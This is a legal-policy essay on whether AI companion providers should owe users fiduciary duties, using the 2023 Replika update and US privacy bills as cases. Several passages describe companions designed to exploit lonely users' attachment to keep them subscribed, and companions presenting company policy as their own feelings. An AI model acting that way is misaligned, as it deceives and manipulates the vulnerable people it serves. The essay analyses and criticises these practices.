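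Khan and Pozen's objection is stronger for a companion funded by advertising than it was for Facebook. Facebook could only choose which posts to show, but a companion provider can try to prolong sessions through the words of someone the user thinks of as a friend. The provider could hardly claim to put a lonely user's interests first while selling each extra hour to advertisers. It could still meet a limited duty if it showed advertisements without using what the user confided to choose them, and didn't train the companion to prolong conversations.

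### From advertising to renewal

Many companion users pay a subscription, which seems to answer Khan and Pozen's point about who the customers are, because the provider no longer has to please an advertiser. Balkin wrote in 2020 that the fiduciary model applies whether or not users pay fees or subscribe.

A flat price removes the provider's direct reason to prolong each conversation, but it makes renewals very valuable. Suppose a companion costs $10 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $100. If the provider cuts cancellations to 5%, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and pays $200.

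Some users cancel because they find the companion dull or the price too high, and a provider that keeps them by improving the product benefits them. Others cancel because they have made friends, started a relationship or feel better. The provider loses the same $10 a month in each case, and it can prevent both kinds of cancellation by making users more attached. Its ideal customer may be someone who talks for ten minutes a day, which costs little to serve, and is too attached to delete the app.

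So with subscription revenue, the conflict arises when the user might leave, rather than over the length of each session. This conflict is also harder to see. A regulator could ask for figures on time spent, but a low cancellation rate may reflect a good product, dependent users, or both. A provider that sells both subscriptions and advertising, as Character.AI did, has both conflicts.

This is still a more ordinary conflict than Facebook's. A therapist who charges by the session loses income when a patient recovers, but we still think therapists can be loyal, and we expect them to end treatment when patients no longer need it. Even on the thick reading, we could expect the same of a subscription companion's provider if the law gave it a reason to accept the lost renewals. Khan and Pozen's claim that loyalty is implausible is therefore too strong for these products, though they are right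 that a provider will not become loyal merely because the user pays.

### Doctors, friends and chatbots

Khan and Pozen raise several objections to Balkin's comparison of online companies to doctors and lawyers. Doctors apply specialised knowledge to a particular patient's problem, while Facebook provides access to a communications network. Doctors need sensitive information to do their work, but Facebook does not need to track people around the internet to show them their friends' photographs. It collects the data in exchange for the service. Patients also understand the basic terms of their relationship with a doctor, whereas surveys suggested that more than two thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits.

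Pozen added in the interview with Fitch that the court decisions most helpful to Balkin stress the close personal relationship between a fiduciary and the person he serves. Facebook has no such relationship with its billions of users.

Daniel Solove thinks the critique takes the analogy "far too literally". In his TeachPrivacy essay, he explains that he wanted to adapt some ideas from fiduciary law to privacy and never meant to apply that law directly to technology companies. Tuch also argues that judges may need a good analogy to decide whether an unfamiliar relationship is fiduciary, but a legislature can impose a fiduciary duty by statute without one. Several states had proposed imposing such a duty on stockbrokers, whom courts often do not regard as fiduciaries.

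These replies defend the proposal by making it depend less on the comparison with doctors, but parts of that comparison do hold for companion AI. A companion cannot respond to a user's grief unless the user mentions the death, and it will be a poor companion if it has forgotten the death by the next day. Disclosure is therefore part of the service, as it is when a patient sees a doctor. This justifies the companion remembering the death, but not every other use the provider might make of the conversation, such as selling advertising.

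The point about personal relationships is also much weaker for companion AI. Many users tell a chatbot things they would not tell other people, so the relationship is close on their side, even though nobody at the company may know they exist. As for consent, subscribers know what they pay and that they are talking to software, but they are much less likely to know what the provider trained it to achieve.

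Khan and Pozen's point about expertise remains, and it matters more for companion AI than it did for Facebook. Medicine has a body of knowledge about what is good for patients, and doctors can testify about whether another doctor fell short. There is no comparable science of being a good companion. Most companion apps imitate a friend or a lover, and the law does not ordinarily treat either as a fiduciary. *Fiduciary Creep* (2020), a post on Balkinization, quotes James Grimmelmann, a technology law scholar who observed in 2014 that academics were proposing to treat "legislators, judges, jurors, and even friends" as fiduciaries, and mentions others who worry about stretching the idea so far from its original uses.

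The missing expertise is a problem only for thick loyalty. A provider that had to serve a widower's best interests would have to judge whether talking to an imitation of his wife every evening comforts him or keeps him from recovering, and reasonable people would disagree. But nobody needs a professional qualification to see that the imitation should not beg him to buy a more expensive plan. People likewise readily recognise when a friend has betrayed them, even though friends have no professional standards.

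### Too vague or too weak

Critics have called the duty both too vague to apply and too weak to matter. These complaints are consistent because they concern different readings of the duty.

The criticism that the duty would be too weak applies to thin loyalty. Federal and state laws already forbid unfair, deceptive and fraudulent business practices, so Pozen saw little point in a new duty not to be a con artist. He also feared that it would excuse all but the most outrageous conduct. He would rather regulators enforced existing law.

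Piety doubts that fiduciary duties do much even where they are well established. Directors are fiduciaries, yet Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. The board of Harvey Weinstein's film company approved a contract that set escalating fines for his misconduct, apparently calculating that his talent would earn more than his behaviour would cost. Shareholders who sue over such conduct face the business judgment rule and many procedural obstacles, and directors who lose are often insured. She adds that disclosure usually protects all but the grossest conflicts of interest.

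Tuch relies on the same business judgment rule to show that directors could safely favour users, though the courts' deference also lets directors be careless. But the rule protects directors from their shareholders, and a legislature that imposed a duty on companion providers would not have to give them the same protection from users. Tuch suggests that if companies ignore the duty, lawmakers could increase the penalties or the chance of detection, as with any other rule.

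Piety is also less confident than Khan and Pozen that existing consumer protection law is enough, because the Supreme Court has become more hostile to regulation of commercial speech. She suspects that Balkin was looking for a new legal basis for rules whose old basis had weakened.

The objection that a duty of loyalty would be weak is less convincing for companion AI than for social media. Suppose a user has told her companion that she was abandoned as a child, and when she opens the cancellation page, it says it is afraid of being left. The companion may not have said anything false about the price or the product. A regulator might call this an unfair practice, but would have to fit it into a category designed for buyers and sellers who deal at arm's length. It is plainly a betrayal by something she confided in. Even a weak duty of loyalty would therefore add something, because much of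 what could go wrong involves exploiting trust without lying.

The charge of vagueness applies mainly to thick loyalty, and the vagueness is worse for companion AI. Tuch concedes that Balkin's supporters have not said how broad or how strict the duties would be. Most Facebook users would at least welcome some of the same changes, such as better privacy, but what is best for someone in a friendship depends on the person. A nightly conversation may help an elderly man who cannot leave his house and harm a teenager who is avoiding school. A cautious provider might respond by making its companion bland for both.

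The limits of thin loyalty are also unclear. Piety argues that nobody can separate manipulative advertising from the rest because "it is virtually all manipulative". Companion AI raises a similar problem because customers pay for warmth, and warmth also keeps them subscribed. But a court can ask whether the provider made the companion warmer at the points where users try to leave, and whether it did so to keep them paying, without classifying every affectionate sentence.

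Cohen, as summarised in LPE Project's *Information Fiduciaries*, adds that automated processes running in real time and at scale are difficult to govern. A doctor decides how to treat each patient, but no employee of a companion provider decides what the software will say to a particular user, so there may be no individual decision for a court to examine. A workable duty would have to apply to the decisions people do make, which concern training data, objectives, tests and prices.

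### Whether the label crowds out other reforms

Khan and Pozen's last objection is political. Legislators have limited time, and the fiduciary idea appeals to them because it seems to require so little of anyone. Lawmakers could make platforms into fiduciaries or attack their market power and business models, but Khan and Pozen predict that they "very likely will not do both". The fiduciary idea would then "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger reforms. Pozen told Fitch that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the proposal should "give pause" to anyone who hoped to break up Facebook.

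Khan and Pozen prefer to compare large platforms to public infrastructure, such as railways, and the data they collect to pollution. The first comparison suggests duties to serve everyone on equal terms and limits on which businesses a platform may enter. The second suggests taxes on collecting data and liability for data "spills". They also mention outright bans on particular ways of earning revenue, which would not require breaking up a company.

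Balkin answered that nobody should have to choose between the fiduciary model and competition law. In his 2020 abstract, he describes the model as no substitute for competition law and warns that relying on competition law alone might make some threats to privacy worse. Tuch expressly leaves Khan and Pozen's political prediction aside, so his defence does not answer it. In his symposium paper, *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, Grimmelmann finds the idea helpful for describing users' privacy interests and a good starting point for thinking about platforms' recommendations, but of no use for other urgent problems with platforms.

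Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in his LPE Project post that the fiduciary idea also doesn't cover much of the data economy, because data brokers, car makers and thermostat companies collect personal information without having anything like a client relationship with the people it describes. He values the idea as a guide for drafting privacy laws that go further than fiduciary law would.

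This objection is much weaker for dedicated companion apps. Facebook's critics could plausibly blame its market power, because people who disliked the site had few other places to find their friends, but a companion app has hundreds of rivals. More competition would not obviously help a dependent user, because companies might compete to be the hardest to leave. Feld's complaint about coverage also matters less, because the main worry is what the provider itself does to someone who trusts it.

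Two of Khan and Pozen's concerns do carry over. Most companion use takes place on ChatGPT, whose provider is large enough to raise the usual questions about market power. And people who want to leave a provider usually cannot take their companion with them. Pozen suggested that rules requiring services to work together could help users get out of unhealthy online environments. For companion AI, that might mean a right to move one's chat history and the companion's memories to another provider. This would weaken the hold a provider has from being the only place where the companion exists, though a user could become just as dependent on the next provider.

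How much a fiduciary law would displace other measures depends on what its sponsors offer providers in return for accepting it. The voluntary bargain that Balkin and Zittrain proposed in 2016 would have overridden many state laws, and Pozen called it "a raw deal for the public". That criticism applies fully to any companion AI bill that offered providers the same relief from state laws in exchange for a weak duty. A demanding duty without that relief would itself be a structural reform, because providers that depended on users' attention or attachment would have to find another way to make money.

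## Replika's 2023 change and the test for a fiduciary relationship

Replika is the best-documented case for testing whether a court could find that a companion provider is already a fiduciary. In February 2023 Luka, the company that runs the app, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic roleplay with users. Many users regarded their companion as a partner or spouse and reacted as if it had rejected them.

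### From the Italian order to the fine

Basic chat on Replika was free. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Subscribers could use erotic roleplay and choose whether their companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that 250,000 of the app's 2 million users paid.

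On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It acted after press reports that Replika put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk, according to JD Supra. Luka said the app was for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Luka had 20 days to meet the regulator's demands or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

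Within days, companions in every country began refusing sexual messages with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka had issued no patch notes or official communication about the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*.

Accounts differ on the reason for the removal. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a response to the Italian order. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told Tong that neither the order nor pressure from investors had anything to do with it, and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. She said that Replika's mission was to provide a supportive friend, and that romance would go no further than in a PG-13 film.

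Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had designated his companion, Lily Rose, as his wife. He told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self". Another user said that Luka had in effect "lobotomized" his Replika. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March Kuyda offered all users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, the option of switching back to the earlier version. She wrote in a post, quoted by Tong, that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Luka also planned a separate app for romance.

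On 19 May 2025, the Garante announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no means of checking ages. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were deficient. None of these findings concerned the users who had lost their companions. The Garante also opened a new investigation into how Luka trained its model, and an appeal was pending, according to the press release.

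### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After an update removed erotic roleplay, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts had not risen over the same weeks of 2022, and it did not rise after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the increase.

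The findings on mental health are weaker. The number of posts that mentioned a mental health problem rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Lange cites this as a roughly fivefold rise, but a multiple calculated from four posts means little. Upset people are also more likely to post, so the figures cannot show how the average user fared.

An experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it became cold and rejecting, and 39 if it became cold but the company let users go back to the old version. The users were reacting to an imagined event, but their ratings suggest that Luka's offer in March would have eased the loss without undoing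 it.

Users of companion AIs other than Replika have also shown distress after disruptions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a later study of 30 disruptions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling on Reddit increased immediately afterwards, and several reactions were worse when users had little support through the change.

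### Three ways to find an undertaking

A court deciding whether Luka's relationship with its users is fiduciary on its facts would ask whether Luka undertook to act for them and whether they reasonably relied on that undertaking. Luka never expressly agreed to act for them, but three writers argued in 2026 that a provider can give an undertaking without putting it in a contract.

Lange finds the provider's undertaking in the product's design. A companion that remembers what a user said yesterday and expresses concern about it today invites him to rely on the company that maintains it. The strength of the undertaking depends on the system's purpose, how much it encourages people to disclose, and how long the company intends them to keep using it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the provider owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and the same three factors determine how much each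 duty requires. Lange thinks the provider of a general assistant can also owe these duties if someone has customised the assistant and confided in it for months.

Marks would have courts examine how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Under this test, a company that offers a chatbot to users can owe them a fiduciary duty because of what the chatbot says, even if no employee wrote or approved it. But the duty covers only what the system in effect undertook to do. Marks also distinguishes systems that companies market for a fiduciary's role from systems that never claimed the authority users attribute to them. He thinks judges can apply this test without new legislation.

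Erickson proposes the simplest test, which is whether a company designed its conversational agent to seem human and act like an adviser. If it did, he argues, it takes on corresponding responsibilities. He anticipates the objection that a chatbot is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. He answers that a hammer does not adapt to its owner's psychology or offer guidance on every part of life, and that the duty would fall on the company anyway.

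These tests could lead to different results for a general assistant. Suppose a woman instructs ChatGPT to play a devoted boyfriend and talks to it every night for a year. Erickson and Lange would probably find a duty, because the product seems human and she has come to rely on it. A duty is less certain under Marks's test, because the woman wrote the role herself. His approach is the most useful for a court, which could examine advertisements, design documents and transcripts. But his point about the chatbot's own words needs a limit, or users could make a company their fiduciary by telling its chatbot to promise them loyalty.

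### Friends as fiduciaries

It would be easier to argue that companion providers owe users a fiduciary duty if human friends, whom companions imitate, could owe one too. Leib (2009), in *Friends as Fiduciaries*, argues that the law should treat close friends as fiduciaries in some contexts, and that some courts already do. He imagines two old friends, John and David, who have talked for years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company in China. David gives the idea to an acquaintance and receives a consulting contract worth $1 million. John has no contract with David and no property right in the idea, but Leib thinks fiduciary law could give him a claim because David profited from betraying a friend's trust.

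Leib considers whether friendship is too equal and reciprocal for fiduciary law, and whether friends are too free to leave. These concerns pose little obstacle with Replika, because Luka and its users are not equals, only the users confide anything, and they cannot take their companions with them when they leave. However, David knew John and had earned his trust, whereas perhaps nobody at Luka had ever heard of Butterworth.

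Clare Huntington, who teaches family law at Columbia, suggests a way around this difficulty. She says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that people feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot, "but they're actually in a relationship with a ...". She would adapt the principles of family law, which protects people from abuse in intimate relationships, rather than those of fiduciary law. Velasco, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, also worries about extending fiduciary law to new areas, which he thinks often "does not quite work" because that law is so demanding.

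### Applying the test to Luka

Luka clearly had discretion over something important to its users. One update changed companions around the world, and even people who had never paid for erotic roleplay noticed a different personality. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, contrasts this power with that of parents who hire a nanny. The parents can set her hours and ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. Luka could change Lily Rose's temperament while Butterworth's relationship with her apparently continued.

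Users were also vulnerable, because they could not foresee or prevent the update and no competitor could supply the same companion. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums and found that respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. People who join such forums are probably more attached than most users, but a fact-based test looks at particular relationships, so the average user's feelings would not decide a case like Butterworth's.

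The undertaking is harder to establish. Luka markets Replika as "The AI companion who cares" and "always here to listen and talk", as IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* notes, and has promised on its website a companion "always on your side". That last phrase comes unusually close to a promise of loyalty, though a slogan is weak evidence by itself because companies constantly tell customers that they care. The companion then behaved as though the promise were true, in private conversations that sometimes went on for years. Luka also offered subscribers a spouse with whom they could exchange vows.

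Kuyda told Tong that users were never meant to get so involved with their chatbots and that "we never promised any adult content". The first claim is hard to believe of a company that offered marriage. She may be right about the second, but a trustee can undertake to act for a beneficiary without promising any particular investment. Luka could likewise have undertaken to look after its users' interests without promising them erotic roleplay forever.

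Reliance would be reasonable for some users and not for others. A man who had bought a lifetime subscription and talked to the same companion for three years had good reason to expect some continuity, unlike someone who had tried the free version for a week. A court could therefore reasonably find that Luka owed fiduciary duties to its long-standing subscribers, but Luka could not have known in advance exactly which users would qualify. For a product with millions of users, this is a strong argument for a statute that defines who is covered.

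### What candour, good faith and care would have required

A duty of candour would have required Luka to announce the change in advance, explain it and give users time to decide whether to stay. Lange would also require providers to preserve users' access to their conversation history. The Italian order required Luka to stop processing data in Italy immediately, but it did not prevent Luka from taking these steps for users everywhere else.

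The companions' replies were not candid either. "Let's do something we're both comfortable with" presents a company's policy as the companion's own reluctance, which may be partly why users felt sexually rejected. A notice that Luka had changed its rules would have been more accurate and probably less hurtful. Lange's version of candour, applied at sign-up, would rule out a companion that expresses commitments its provider will not back. A companion's marriage vows, for example, are hard to reconcile with its provider's reserved right to change or discontinue it.

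Good faith concerns the reasons for a change. According to Lange, a provider may design a new product much as it likes, but it may not remake an existing one to fit its own view of how people should use it. He compares a provider that does this to a trustee who invests competently and in the beneficiary's financial interest but lets her own ideology drive her choices. A provider may make changes to comply with the law or protect children, as long as that is the real reason.

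Kuyda gave up what would have been Luka's best defence when she denied that the Italian order had influenced her. She did mention safety, which would count in Luka's favour if she meant keeping children away from sexual material. But she also wanted Replika to be a supportive friend, with romance kept to PG-13, and that is close to what Lange says a provider may not impose. The March reversal fits Lange's rule well because it restored the old design to people who had signed up for it and gave later users no claim to it.

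A duty of care would have required Luka to find out how the update was likely to affect users. It knew how many subscribers had designated their companion as a spouse, and it could have prepared support for users in distress instead of leaving this to volunteer moderators. It should also have had a working age check long before a regulator demanded one.

### Whether loyalty could have required the change

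A duty of loyalty would have required Luka to keep children away from erotic roleplay, however many subscriptions the feature sold. An effective age check could have done that without taking the feature away from adults.

For adults, the answer depends on how Luka was using the feature. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, though she acknowledged that it had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" pictures. Users collected advertisements they said had drawn them in, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

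If Rodichev is right, Luka had a financial interest in sexual content well before February 2023. Selling adults something they want is not disloyal, but using erotic roleplay to keep users who were worse off for it would have been. The evidence is not enough to tell whether Luka did this. De Freitas and colleagues measured distress at losing a companion, and people can be distressed at losing something that was bad for them.

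Restoring the feature does not prove that Luka was loyal either. Posts mentioning refunds had risen from 3 to 321, so Luka had a commercial reason to give users what they wanted. The outcome is also a poor test, as Butterworth's case shows. While looking online for an explanation, he met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began writing to each other. He may have ended up less isolated, but that does not excuse an unannounced change, just as a profit does not excuse a trustee's undisclosed conflict of interest.

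### Entertainment, exit and disclaimers

Many users know they are playing a game. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) treats conversations with chatbots as make-believe, like reading a novel or playing a video game. One of its examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she did not believe he was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". If companions are entertainment, a provider may look more like a novelist than a trustee, and novelists have no duty to their readers to keep a character alive.

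Voinea and colleagues nevertheless hold companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm because a company, unlike a novelist, can monitor and alter its product after people have started using it. This does not establish a fiduciary duty, since game developers also update their products without becoming their players' fiduciaries. Lange replies that providers design companions to make users expect commitment through sustained two-way conversation. Companions differ from games in degree here, so Lange's argument supports a duty more strongly for an app that offers a caring spouse than for one that offers a cast of fantasy villains.

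Users' freedom to cancel doesn't rule out a fiduciary duty, since clients can dismiss their lawyers and lawyers are still fiduciaries. That freedom mainly protects people who can tell that something is wrong and who lose little by leaving. A Replika user who left in February 2023 still lost his companion. Huntington would have regulators ask whether a product's design allows users to detach, which would make the provider responsible for keeping it possible to leave.

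A provider could also state in its terms of service that it owes no fiduciary duty. Marks would not let standard terms exclude the duty, because companies could then cultivate trust while disclaiming responsibility for it. Lange agrees, and adds that users form expectations of commitment even when they know the companion is software. Their arguments are persuasive for terms that nobody reads. But a prominent warning at the point of sale that Luka might remove romantic features would make it less reasonable for subscribers to rely on keeping them, though it would not entitle Luka to exploit what they had confided.

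### Friendship and paternalism

In *Huck and Jim and Law*, a review of a later book by Leib, Posner predicts that many readers will think anyone who wants to regulate friendship by law does not understand friendship. Leib himself considers whether legal duties might crowd out the trust between friends. This concern is reasonable when both parties are people who care about each other, but it is a weak objection to imposing duties on Luka, which charges a monthly fee and would accept them as part of its business.

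Paternalism is a more serious problem. A provider bound to serve its users' best interests may decide, as Luka did, that they should have a more wholesome companion. Erickson thinks a fiduciary agent asked for advice on vapes could give the information and warn of the risks, as a trusted adviser would, and refuse only egregious requests. Whether a request was egregious would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm was, and on whether it fell on other people.

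Lange argues that good faith protects users against paternalism. A provider that changes an existing companion for its users' own good still needs their authorisation, even if it is right about what is good for them. Where possible, it should give them a choice of settings. Luka could have let adults choose between the old and new versions from the start, instead of seven weeks later.

But Lange's duty of care would have the opposite effect, because a provider that has to look for signs of harm must also decide what counts as harm. Lange proposes that reviewers with no commercial tie to the provider check these judgments. He also concedes that a duty to look for harm gives the provider more power over its users. That is a good reason to limit monitoring to signs of serious harm when users are confiding details of their sexual and romantic lives.

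### Models that users run themselves

Some people download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computers instead of using a provider. If Butterworth had done this, no company could have changed Lily Rose overnight or read his messages. Lange leaves open whether the original developer, the person running the model, or nobody owes a fiduciary duty in such cases.

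The developer did choose how to train the model, and a model trained to make users feel guilty for leaving would still do so on a private machine. But the developer has no continuing control over that copy and may not know that the user exists. Product liability law probably fits this situation better than a duty of loyalty. Many companion apps fall somewhere in between, because one company trains the model and another runs the app. Lange would divide the duties according to control. The developer would be responsible for the objectives it set in training, and the app's operator for the persona, monitoring and updates.

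## Loyalty duties in general privacy bills

A statute could specify which companies owe a duty of loyalty, so that courts would not have to examine each user's dealings with a provider. American legislators have proposed such statutes since 2018, in general privacy bills that would cover most companies that handle personal data. Neither Congress nor New York, where the boldest version appeared, has enacted one. The bills still matter for companion AI because most define disloyalty partly by the harm it causes, and the harm from a companion is often emotional.

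To test these loyalty duties, suppose a provider discovers that lonely subscribers renew more often when their companion says it has been waiting for them all day. The provider configures the companion to say this to anyone who mentions being alone. One user, a retired teacher, gives up her weekly choir to talk to it. The provider keeps her chats secure, she can easily afford the $10 a month, and she is in no physical danger.

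### Richards and Hartzog's model law

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed the most detailed version of the duty, which they call data loyalty. They argue that loyalty should mean serving users' best interests rather than obeying their instructions, because users have much less knowledge and power than the companies. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) turns the theory into a model law for states to enact.

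The model starts with a general duty not to handle people's data, or design technology, in a way that conflicts with their best interests. A conflict exists when the company's benefit is out of proportion to the risk it imposes on the people who trust it. Richards and colleagues describe this as a duty not to betray. Despite the "best interests" wording, the duty is less demanding than the thick loyalty Khan and Pozen had in mind, because a company may pursue its own interests as long as this doesn't come at its users' expense.

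By its drafters' own account the general duty is relatively weak. They therefore add five stricter subsidiary duties, each a specific rule for a situation where they expect betrayal to do serious damage:

- Collection: a company may collect only the data it strictly needs for the service a person requested, or for another legitimate interest.
- Personalisation: it may not target advertising disloyally, and may not target it at all by tracking people across other companies' services.
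- Gatekeeping: it must control outsiders' access to users' data and bind anyone who receives the data to the same rules.
- Influence: it may not design its products in an unfair, deceptive or abusive way.
- Mediation: it must take reasonable precautions when its product brings users into contact with other people.

Mediation hardly applies to a one-to-one companion, but influence matters a great deal because it covers what a design does to users even if no data leaves the company. The drafters took the concept of abusive design from consumer finance law, where it includes taking unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. That is close to what happened to the teacher.

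The model also covers the right kinds of harm, including emotional distress, manipulation and damage to personal relationships. Richards and colleagues say they added a category called "loss" to cover attention theft, loneliness and opportunity costs. The statutory definition gives only attention capture and opportunity costs as examples, but does not limit loss to those. The teacher's missed choir practice would be an opportunity cost.

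A user could sue the provider directly, and the provider could not use its standard terms to waive that right or require arbitration. She could also recover the provider's gain instead of proving her own loss. Richards and colleagues chose this remedy because a right to compensation alone would again require her to prove harm.

A user's consent would not excuse the provider, just as a customer cannot consent to buy unsafe food. This rule is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, which accepts informed consent. It would stop providers from escaping the duty by having users tick a consent box, but it would also stop them from offering a disloyal design to an adult who wanted it after an honest explanation.

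The hardest part of the teacher's case would be comparing benefit with risk. A provider could argue that $10 a month is a modest benefit. Richards and colleagues quote the clause in two places, and one version makes this argument easier because it requires the imbalance to be "significantly" disproportionate. The teacher's best reply is that the model includes collective as well as individual risk. A court could then compare what the company earned from all its lonely subscribers with what the waiting line did to them as a group.

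### Making the duty less vague

Critics of data loyalty ask how a company could know what is best for each user. The drafters answer partly by limiting the duty to a person's exposure, meaning how vulnerable she has made herself by trusting the company with her data and online experiences. The company must consider how long the relationship has lasted, how sensitive the data is, and how much it controls what she sees and can choose. In the drafters' example, Google need not remind Android users to brush their teeth, but a dental health app might have to. Neither company could sell users' data to insurers who might use it against them.

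If a provider owes more to users who are more exposed to it, a companion provider owes a great deal. The teacher has confided in her companion for months, and the provider determines how it talks to her. Her exposure explains why the provider owes her more than the provider of a weather app would, but the provider can't determine from it whether an hour of conversation every night is good for her.

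Richards and colleagues would also judge companies by the interests of reasonable users as a group, not by each user's wishes. That makes the duty workable for a product with millions of users, but it could fail to protect the teacher, because a reasonable user with plenty of friends might be charmed to hear that a companion had been waiting all day. Where the interests of different groups conflict, they would have companies put the most vulnerable group first. But they judge vulnerability by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics, and loneliness is not obviously one of them. A legislature adapting the model for companions should probably add emotional dependence to the list.

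The subsidiary duties are more precise than the general duty, and regulators could write new ones as technology changes. The general duty would guide the interpretation of the subsidiary duties and cover disloyal conduct that nobody had foreseen.

In earlier work, Richards and Hartzog suggested another tool, the rebuttable presumption. The law would presume that a particular practice was disloyal unless the company proved otherwise. For companion AI, a statute might presume disloyalty when a provider changes how a companion speaks to lonely users in order to increase renewals. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the change had left users better off, perhaps with a trial that measured their well-being.

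Presumptions suit companion AI better than a bare standard or a flat ban. The provider holds the test results, so it makes sense for the provider to produce them, and a companion that actually helped lonely people could stay on the market. Someone would still have to find out that the provider had adopted the practice, which users cannot do just by using the product.

Together, these devices mostly resolve the vagueness objection for data sales and targeted advertising. They resolve less of it for companionship itself, because reasonable people disagree about how much companionship is good for someone.

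### The Data Care Act and emotional harm

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and 14 other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act in December 2018, drawing on Balkin's comparison of online companies with doctors and lawyers. *Klobuchar, Schatz, Senators Introduce Legislation to Protect Personal Data Online* (Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, 2018) summarised the bill's duty of loyalty as a ban on using data "in ways that harm users", but the bill's actual wording is considerably narrower.

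Under the U.S. Senate's *Data Care Act of 2021* (2021), a use of identifying data is disloyal only if it benefits the provider to the user's detriment. The use must also either cause "reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm" or be "unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable end user".

The requirement that the provider use identifying data is easy to meet. The definition covers anything a company collects online that it could reasonably link to a particular user, which would include the teacher's messages. Even a companion with no long-term memory uses the latest messages to generate its replies. The provider also benefits from the teacher's renewals, and a court could treat the loss of her choir as a detriment, a word the bill does not define.

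Her case is weak on the second test. She has suffered no physical harm, and a subscription she can afford and wants to keep is hardly a material financial loss. Emotional harm, however severe, does not count under the first alternative unless it leads to physical harm. The bill would reach a provider that could foresee a dependent user injuring himself, but not one that foresaw only his growing isolation.

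The "highly offensive" alternative remains, and it requires no particular kind of harm. Whether the teacher could use it depends on how a court described the provider's conduct. A court might say that the companion merely remembered she was lonely and spoke kindly to her, which is what she expected. Or it might say that the provider used her loneliness to sell renewals, which many people would find both unexpected and offensive. The second description is more accurate here, because the provider chose the line for its effect on renewals, but she would need the company's internal records to prove that. Also, most attachment grows out of many pleasant messages, none of which is offensive.

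The Data Care Act covers emotional harm only when the provider's conduct is "highly offensive". Digital Guardian's *Latest Data Privacy Act Aims to Protect Individual's Data Online* criticised the bill for leaving that term undefined. The bill requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write regulations, so the agency could define the term and might specify that exploiting a user's loneliness for profit qualifies. The FTC could also exempt whole categories of provider.

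The teacher could not sue under the bill, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and the states. If a state sued over knowing or repeated violations, the court would calculate the penalty by multiplying the number of harmed users, or the number of days of violation if that was greater, by an amount up to the maximum federal penalty. That maximum is now above $50,000, so a provider that harmed 10,000 users could face a penalty of more than $500 million.

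### New York's data fiduciary

The New York State Assembly's 2019 and 2021 versions of the *New York Privacy Act* contain the strongest loyalty clause of any of these bills, an almost pure form of thick loyalty. Both have a section headed "Data fiduciary" that would require companies that collect personal information to act in consumers' best interests "without regard to the interests of the entity".

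The section also lists the "privacy risks" against which companies must protect people's data. These include psychological harm, such as anxiety, embarrassment and fear, and effects that a company could foresee but the consumer could not, if they change her experiences or influence her responses. The second description fits the teacher's case well, because she does not know that the provider chose the waiting line to increase renewals.

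The drafting weakens these promises. The bill follows its general duty with a specific ban on disloyal uses of data, which copies the Data Care Act's threshold of physical harm, financial harm or highly offensive conduct. It also keeps the federal terms "online service provider" and "end user", which it does not define. A provider would argue that the specific ban shows what loyalty means, and that the list of privacy risks concerns only data security. The teacher would reply that the best-interests duty is in a separate clause with no harm threshold.

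Her reading is better, because the best-interests clause would otherwise add almost nothing. On that reading, the clause would require the provider to drop the waiting line even though the line makes money. It would not clearly require the companion to send her back to her choir, since the bill measures the duty by what a reasonable consumer would expect. A court would still have to distinguish exploiting her loneliness from failing to cure it.

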